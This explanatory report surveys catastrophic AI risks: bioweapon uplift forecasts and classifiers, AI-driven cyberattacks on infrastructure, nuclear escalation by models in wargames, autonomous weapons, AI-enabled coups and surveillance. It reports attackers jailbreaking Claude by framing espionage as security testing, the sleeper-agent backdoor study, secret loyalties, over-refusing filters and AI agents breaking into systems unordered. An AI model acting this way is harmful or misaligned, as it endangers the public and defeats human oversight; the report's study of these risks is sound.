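That complaint is fair, because outsiders can't easily check a threshold that rests on a panel's overall impression. The automated tests are more objective, but they are getting old. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* dates the newest one for CB-2, the RNA task, to May 2026.

Researchers also train AI systems on biological data such as genomes, and these may supply some of the originality that chatbots lack. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes a 2025 system that produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which pointed to a possible therapy. Such tools have mostly needed a specialist to run them. An AI agent that could operate them for a user would put advanced biological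 design within reach of people who could not do it themselves.

### What forecasters expect

Because no such catastrophe has happened, researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% when the specialists were asked to suppose that language models had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives 2028 as the year being forecast.

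If those rates held for ten years, the chance of such an epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and about 14% at the higher. In the earlier arithmetic, this is equivalent to increasing the number of capable people from 3,000 to 15,000, with the odds for each person kept at one in a million. The supposition about virology is no longer far-fetched, given the recent test scores, although a top team would also score well above the average expert.

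Active Site's trial gave a rare chance to check this kind of judgement against a result. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the trial's result, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
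|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about viruses overestimated the most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so the comparison is rough, but it is still a reason to discount specialists' estimates of how much AI will help amateurs. By contrast, forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI test scores would rise.

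The result changed their estimates of the danger only slightly. Among the 65 who answered again, the median risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. "Large" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and accidents such as laboratory leaks counted too, so the risk of a deliberate attack must be lower. The middle half of the answers in the first survey ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold spread, so the median deserves little weight.

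Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. The forecasters' median probability of a large outbreak would then rise to 0.7%. But they expected fewer novices to succeed with models, with median forecasts of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

### Safeguards that biological risk has triggered

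Companies have taken precautions against biological and chemical misuse without waiting for proof that their models would help attackers. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it turned on the protections it reserves for models with "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The system card, *ChatGPT agent*, acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information as one of four areas where the company thinks future models are most likely to pose severe risks.

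Anthropic reasons similarly about wider access. It finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, so it acts as if the model has. Classifiers (programs that check conversations as they happen) block dangerous requests, and only approved users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to find ways around these filters, and protects the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. It judges the remaining risk of catastrophe to be low but not negligible. This is the company's assessment of its own product, but outsiders can use the published test results to challenge it.

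Such filters also hinder legitimate science, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% after too many had hit harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic offers the general public Fable, with strong safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with looser safeguards (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). This arrangement makes sense if the main danger is wider access. It protects less against a trained insider at an approved laboratory, who is the person most able to use the model's help.

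A classifier also protects only against misuse of models that a company keeps on its own computers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% on the virology test, within a few points of Anthropic's best scores. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so people can run them without a classifier.

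## Cyberattacks on essential services

Hacking lacks many of the obstacles that stop an amateur from making a pathogen. An attacker needs no controlled materials or laboratory, and can leave much of the work to an AI agent. Cyberattacks also happen every day, so there is far more evidence about this danger than about engineered pandemics. But they rarely hurt anyone directly. To cause a catastrophe, a cyberattack would have to cut off the services that keep people alive, in many places at once, for longer than people can manage without them.

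### From a software flaw to failing services

Most attacks start with a flaw in a program or a mistake in its setup. If a hacker uses one to shut down a single waterworks, the emergency is local, and neighbouring utilities can send tankers and engineers. The damage can be much greater when many operators run the same software, because one flaw then exposes all of them. Suppose each of five services has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given week. The chance that all five fail in the same week is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but it could be close to 1 in 100 if all five depend on the same flawed program.

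Essential services also depend on one another. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, and power companies need telephone networks to direct their repair crews. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel deliveries, and fuel depots need electricity and a way to take payment. One failure can therefore cause others and make all of them harder to repair. Reserves of fuel, clean water and medicine usually last for days or a few weeks, so the number of deaths would depend mainly on how long the repairs took.

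In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for many AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell this AI, so they know it well but also have a commercial interest in how people see it.

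### The race between finding and fixing flaws

Software makers fix a flaw by issuing a patch, which every operator then has to install. The patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so an operator who delays may be in more danger than before. Even hackers linked to states often use flaws that already have a patch, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose annual report is covered in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

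When repairs keep pace with discoveries, the number of known but unfixed software flaws equals the number found per month multiplied by the average number of months each takes to fix. If people find 100 flaws a month in the software that a country's utilities use, and each takes two months to fix everywhere, 200 flaws are known but unfixed at any time.

These starting figures are invented, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates how fast discovery has grown. It counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. An increase of 262% would turn 100 discoveries a month into 362.

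| Flaws found per month | Repair | Open flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Two months on average | 200 |
| 362 | Two months on average | 724 |
| 362 | 17 days on average | 200 |
| 362 | No more than 150 a month | 2,744 after a year, and still rising |

The last row, which starts from 200 open flaws, is the most worrying because a team with a fixed capacity never catches up. AI can help programmers write patches faster, but installing them often takes longer. A hospital cannot restart its equipment whenever a patch arrives, and some industrial machines are so old that nobody makes patches for them. In an earlier forecast for the years to 2027, the NCSC expected some systems to keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion to be more vulnerable.

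The example does not account for the limited number of flaws in old software, which favours defenders because attackers cannot use any flaw that defenders find and fix first. Martin reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month in autumn 2026. If programmers add new flaws more slowly than AI finds the old ones, the surge will eventually end with safer software, but the danger is greatest before then.

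### Why the same AI helps both sides

An AI system that can find software flaws can help attackers exploit them as well as help programmers fix them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software first, and offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

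Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. The spike in recorded flaws may partly reflect a sudden increase in companies' spending on the search. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

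Defenders mostly need to find flaws, and they use exploitation mainly to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Attackers need to exploit flaws, which published patches often reveal to them. An advance in exploitation alone therefore gives operators less time to install a patch.

Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, thinks AI favours attackers for now. He argues that an attacker's software can easily tell whether a break-in has worked, and a clear signal like this lets AI work unsupervised (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders rarely get such a signal, and their mistakes can cause the outage they are trying to prevent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, with no attacker involved. Chismon concludes that a person has to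 weigh each defensive action.

The NCSC nevertheless predicts in its annual report that defenders will keep the structural advantage, because they own the systems and can monitor and change them. The two views are compatible if preparation takes time. Attackers can use a new model on the day they get it, while a water company may need years to replace its equipment. Some defensive steps can go faster. The FBI wants organisations to isolate machines and cancel stolen passwords automatically, and let staff review the decision afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). That is a reasonable exception to Chismon's rule, since a cancelled password is easy to replace.

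According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, if both sides had comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage would shift to areas where people can still do things that AI cannot, such as insider threats and operations against physical machinery. Power and water companies are exposed to both.

### How well AI attacks test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by having them attack simulated networks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attack would take human professionals about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, but Epoch AI reports that in a later test it completed that one too, in 3 of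 10 attempts.

By December the institute had a much harder test called Zero Energy, a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in computing, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had taken five months to build, and the institute's chief executive had expected it to last much longer as a test.

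The results need some discounting. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the public version's safeguards. Even so, at $168 an attempt, skilled labour no longer limits how many networks someone can attack at once. Zero Energy is a company's office network, however, and breaking into a utility's offices is not the same as controlling its pumps. Cooling Tower is more relevant to essential services, but it is a single simulated plant.

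### Attacks by people using AI

In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of a largely automated espionage campaign, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. The attackers got Claude to take part by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Claude's output sometimes included made-up passwords or described public information as secret, so people still had to check it.

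A year later this kind of automation was available to ordinary criminals. ARTEX, a free program intended for testing an organisation's own defences, uses language models to run a break-in from the first scan to the theft of data. In a November 2026 alert, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI reported that attackers had been using it since August against targets in energy, healthcare, finance and other sectors. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and people with minimal technical skill could attack several targets at once. The compromise of one shared supplier, a cloud backup service, led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies still circulate.

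As of 3 November 2026, experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the record number of patches. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise largely to hacking programs such as ARTEX, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency added that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also easy to detect, though their makers may change that.

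On 5 December the FBI extended its warning to AI-driven attacks in general, saying that campaigns since at least October had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. The FBI named no victims (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). But the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. AI agents also broke into real systems in 2026 without anyone ordering them to.

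These reports are good evidence that AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and possible for more people to carry out. They are weak evidence of a coming catastrophe, because the incidents they describe in detail are mostly data thefts, and stealing a hospital's records doesn't stop its ventilators. However, the NCSC thinks it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, so it can stop services as well as expose data.

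### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Computers use digital signatures, for example, to check that an update comes from the software's maker. An attacker who could forge those signatures could use updates to spread an attack. A flaw in the underlying mathematics would affect every product that relies on it, even carefully programmed ones.

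AI had begun to find such flaws by the summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from July, describes researchers using Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected a system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

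OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the cryptographic methods in which they had found weaknesses or publish their research methods, and they told the US government before the public. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official American post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. American agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out a threat to a few targets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse.

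In July, before these findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the US government's call to speed up this move. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own transitions by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

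Here the repair time in the earlier formula matters more than the number of flaws. A cloud company can replace its cryptography centrally, but a utility may have thousands of meters and controllers in the field, some of which cannot run the new algorithms. The companies' secrecy gives utilities time for repairs only until another laboratory or a hostile state makes the same discovery, and two companies have already made it independently.

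### The worst attacks so far

NotPetya remains the usual benchmark for damaging cyberattacks. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread within hours to companies around the world, partly through a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, which took ten days.

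| Attack | Cost | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | No reliable figure; about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | None confirmed |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | About $4 billion by a common estimate | None confirmed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion | None confirmed |
| Change Healthcare, US medical payments, 2024 | About $3 billion to its owner | None confirmed |
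| Synnovis, London blood testing, 2024 | About £33 million to the company | One, to which a delayed test contributed |

Confirmed deaths understate the harm, because doctors seldom record a computer failure as a cause of death. Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota compared American hospitals before and after ransomware attacks, and estimated that the attacks killed 42 to 67 elderly or disabled patients on the Medicare insurance programme from 2016 to 2021. Even ten times that number would be hundreds of deaths over six years.

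NotPetya did about ten times the damage that counts as catastrophic under California's law, without a single confirmed death.

### Whether a cyberattack alone could kill on a mass scale

The best argument against the idea that a cyberattack on essential services could be catastrophic is that people have restored services quickly after past outages. Ukrainian engineers ended the 2015 power cut by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. In April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for reasons unrelated to hacking, and most homes had it back by the next morning. Russia has had skilled hackers, years of preparation and a strong motive to black out Ukraine since 2022, but its missiles and drones have done far more damage to the grid than its cyberattacks. Power stations also differ in their equipment, so an attack that works on one may fail on another.

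Longer outages are much deadlier. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, some areas had no electricity for most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that there were 2,975 excess deaths in the following six months, or about 0.09% of the population. The same proportion of the US population would be roughly 300,000 people. The comparison is crude because the storm also destroyed roads and homes, but Puerto Rico received food, fuel and repair crews from the mainland, and a whole country without power might not get such help.

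Simultaneous failures would be harder to recover from than past attacks, because emergency plans assume that help can come from somewhere unaffected. Maersk could rebuild its network because its staff had electricity, could buy new computers and happened to have a surviving copy of crucial data in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine. If thousands of organisations needed the same few specialists and spare parts, recovery would be much slower. AI makes this worse in one way, since an attacker can run more copies of a model while the number of experienced grid engineers stays the same.

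Recovery time depends heavily on whether the attack damages machines or only the software that controls them. Engineers can reload software in days or weeks, but a large transformer can take years to replace. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges showed around 2010 that software can cause physical damage, but it hit one facility after years of work, probably by two governments. To keep a large country without power for months, attackers would have to cause similar damage at many differently equipped sites and then overcome attempts to repair them. AI could greatly reduce the labour of studying each site, and the Cooling Tower result is an early sign that it might, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so across a real grid.

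On present evidence, a large AI-assisted attack could plausibly cause more economic damage than NotPetya and kill hundreds or thousands of people by disrupting hospitals and cutting power. Deaths in the hundreds of thousands would require an outage lasting months over a large area. This is possible, but no attack has come close to causing one. Deaths on that scale would be more likely during a war or a pandemic, when repair crews and hospitals were already overstretched. Criminals have less reason to cause such an outage because they want victims who can still pay, but a state at war may want a long blackout.

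## Misuse by states and by people seizing power

Terrorists and criminals have to acquire the means of mass harm before they can use them, but governments already have armies and police, and nine of them have nuclear weapons. The head of a leading AI company can use its most capable systems before anyone outside the company can. Other people are the main restraint on government and company leaders. Advisers may ask for more time, soldiers may refuse an order, and there are too few officials to watch everyone. AI could weaken each of these restraints.

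### How AI could contribute to a nuclear war

AI is more likely to lead a human to order a missile strike than to launch missiles on its own. In one scenario, a military adopts AI to interpret satellite and radar data and to draft options for commanders. During a crisis, the software reports an attack that is not happening, or ranks escalation as the best response. The leader, who has only minutes to decide and cannot check the analysis, orders a strike, and the other side retaliates.

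Even before AI, countries had little time to respond to a nuclear attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than 15 minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were incoming. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. AI might have helped him by checking the signal against other sensors, but it could also have made things worse, because people under time pressure tend to trust a machine's output. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American jet that their system had misidentified as missiles, killing three airmen.

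AI could also start the crisis. US and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). To the targeted government, interference by an AI agent acting without orders would look much like a deliberate attack.

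Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after soot blocked the sunlight. People disagree about how much AI adds to this danger, which has existed for decades.

### What governments have promised about nuclear decisions

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). China had never said this before (MPR News, *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had seemed about to hand control to AI (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). Agreement was easier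 because neither leader was planning to do what they ruled out.

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that have not. However, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have made no formal commitments. Their statements also cover only the final decision, so a leader who ordered a strike because of a faulty AI assessment would still be acting consistently with them.

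Xi and Donald Trump went a little further in September 2026. In its account of their meeting, China said that "AI must be kept under human control", while the United States announced a dialogue on what it called "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The dialogue was due to meet by November. Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building measures because they are voluntary and have no verification or enforcement. A working channel could still help in the rogue-agent scenario by letting a government say quickly that it had not ordered the attack, but the other side would have to believe it, and trust is low. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

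### Language models in simulated crises

Simulations offer some evidence of how language models might advise governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put models that are now long out of date in charge of invented countries. Most escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

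In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

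In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option, and a rule simulating accidents escalated that choice to all-out war. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

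The 95% figure partly reflects the game's design. The game had winners and losers, and in some scenarios the models were told that their opportunity might not come again. The instructions gave one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant personality. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other scenario details.

A different design gave much milder results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five actions in each of 76 escalation scenarios. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

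Part of the gap arises because each game includes many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The contest itself probably accounts for much of the rest of the gap.

The models' inconsistency may be the more useful finding. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and the model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

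Neither study had human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an earlier US-China wargame without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. However, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in an existing wargame. A competent defence ministry would presumably make such changes.

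The simulations therefore give good reason not to rely on an off-the-shelf model's advice in a crisis. They provide very little evidence about how likely nuclear war is, because a real leader has other advisers, can delay a decision, and expects to die if things go wrong. To estimate how much these systems add to the risk, researchers would need to know how commanders use them, and that information is mostly secret.

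### Autonomous weapons and mass attack

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. An ordinary attack drone needs a pilot and a radio link, so the number of pilots limits the size of an attack, and jamming the link can stop the drone. Software on board the drone removes the need for both the pilot and the link.

To carry out a mass attack, someone would obtain thousands of small armed drones, load them with software that recognises people or some category of people, move them close to a city and release them together. Parts of this have already happened. Ukraine made more than two million small drones in 2024. In June 2025 it smuggled 117 of them into Russia in lorries and hit bombers at bases as far away as Siberia, with pilots guiding the drones remotely. Some of those bombers could carry nuclear weapons, so cheap drones may also add to the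 danger of nuclear escalation.

Casualties would rise roughly in proportion to the number of drones, as they do with the quantity of a chemical weapon. If a drone costs $1,000 and three in ten kill one person each, an attacker could kill 3,000 people with 10,000 drones for $10 million. Killing 100,000 would take more than 330,000 drones and about $330 million, before the cost of transport. Many states could afford that, but few groups could assemble such a fleet unnoticed. Defences would also improve after the first attack. Catastrophic numbers of deaths would most plausibly come from a government attacking people in territory it controls, where it doesn't need to hide the drones and the victims have no air defence.

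Such a government would once have needed thousands of willing killers, but with autonomous weapons it needs only technicians and someone to give the order. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign, because the commander did not pick the victims, the programmer did not know where the weapon would be used, and the manufacturer may have sold it for another purpose. This argument is weaker for a deliberate massacre than for a mistake, since a commander who releases weapons against civilians is plainly guilty of a crime. But investigators must first find out who released them, and a drone made of commercial parts with no radio link leaves fewer clues.

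### The UN weapons talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Campaigners hoped that the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 would open negotiations on a binding agreement. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate one by 2028.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the plan became weaker. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 that morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"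 whose contents and legal status remain undecided.

Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result a setback. The news reports *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) and *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attribute the weak outcome to American and Russian opposition. Any member can block consensus, so either country can also block binding rules later. Three days after the conference, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the UN Security Council, where both countries can veto resolutions, that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

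### How AI could help a small group seize power

A person who wants to take over a country needs many other people to go along with it. In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly were slow to act, and within hours legislators got inside and voted to lift martial law.

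Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection. Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants today, as the report's online summary, *AI-enabled coups*, points out. If AI systems can do this work, plotters will no longer need the people who might refuse. The argument concerns future systems that outperform top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects, and that established democracies are also at risk.

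Suppose that a coup needs the cooperation of 20 units and that each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If AI replaces 15 of them and always obeys, the chance rises to 59%. But it is unrealistic to assume that units decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh has argued that soldiers in a coup tend to join whichever side they expect to win. That could make AI even more dangerous, because a small loyal force that moves first might persuade everyone else that the coup will succeed.

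Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make a coup easier. AI systems might be loyal to an institution's leaders rather than to its rules. They might have secret loyalties, inserted during training and hard to detect. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. The evidence is strongest for secret loyalties. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when they saw a particular trigger and to behave normally otherwise. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Writing insecure code is very different from helping with a coup, but the experiment shows that a model with a hidden instruction can pass ordinary checks.

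Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes three routes to power. The most direct is a military coup, in which an army automates its drones, vehicles and communications, and whoever controls the software turns them against the government. A head of state could do this openly by insisting on systems that obey only the head of state, while an insider at a supplier would have to rely on the systems being secretly loyal to them.

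Another route to seizing power is for a private group to build its own armed force. A company with a large lead in AI could use it to design weapons and run factories until it could defeat the state's army. This is the least convincing route for now, because factories take years to build and a government would notice them. It would become more plausible if AI first sped up industry enormously.

The slowest route is for an elected leader to dismantle checks on executive power. The leader replaces civil servants with AI systems, uses them to monitor opponents and find legal pretexts, and gradually weakens the courts and the press. Politicians in several countries have done much of this without AI, but with AI, officials who resign in protest no longer leave the government short of staff.

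### Objections to the coup scenario

The best objection is that armies still depend on people. People load, repair and refuel the machines, and there would have to be far fewer soldiers and police than today before their refusal to follow orders stopped mattering. Militaries also adopt technology slowly, and Perry World House argues that organisations in general take years to absorb new AI capabilities. The military route to seizing power is therefore a later danger than the political route, which doesn't require robots because it relies on office work, the work current AI does best.

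A related objection is that courts, legislatures, rival companies and foreign governments could also use AI to detect a plot or defend themselves. This is true as long as their systems are of similar quality, which is why exclusive access is central to the argument. A lead of a few months might be enough if AI were improving very fast, but would matter little otherwise.

AI systems might also refuse to help with a coup. Developers could train them to put the law above any individual's orders, which might make them harder to corrupt than military officers. But the person planning the coup may be the one who decides how to train them. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone who used AI to seize power would also have to trust it with that power, with few people left to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take control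 for itself.

No one has yet attempted a coup in which AI did the work of soldiers, so concern about one is based on history and on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning is sound enough to take seriously. A successful coup could end self-government without killing many people, and a regime that no longer needed its subjects' cooperation might last much longer than past dictatorships.

### Mass surveillance

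Surveillance used to require a great many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees, or one for every 180 citizens, and even more informants, but it still could not listen to everyone.

Language models make it cheap for governments to analyse what people say. People speak about 16,000 words a day, or roughly 21,000 tokens, the units of text that models process. At $1 per million tokens, analysing one person's speech would cost about two cents a day, or $8 a year. For a country of 80 million people, the cost would be about $600 million a year, which most governments of countries that size could afford. This excludes the cost of recording and transcribing speech, but phones and cameras already capture much of what a government would want.

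There is evidence that simpler tools have worked. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. In June 2017, years before current language models, a police data system in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week, according to a leaked government bulletin. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which the government called education and training.

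Surveillance contributes to a catastrophe by letting rulers find opponents before they can organise, which makes a seizure of power more likely to succeed and harder to reverse. It does not overthrow a government or kill anyone by itself. Police still have to make the arrests, as they did in Xinjiang.

### Persuasion

Persuasion would be a subtler way to gain power. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured it in experiments where nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. When they tuned a model for maximum persuasion, it moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at first. In the conditions they followed up, between a third and a half of the effect remained after a month. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims,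 and more of their claims were false.

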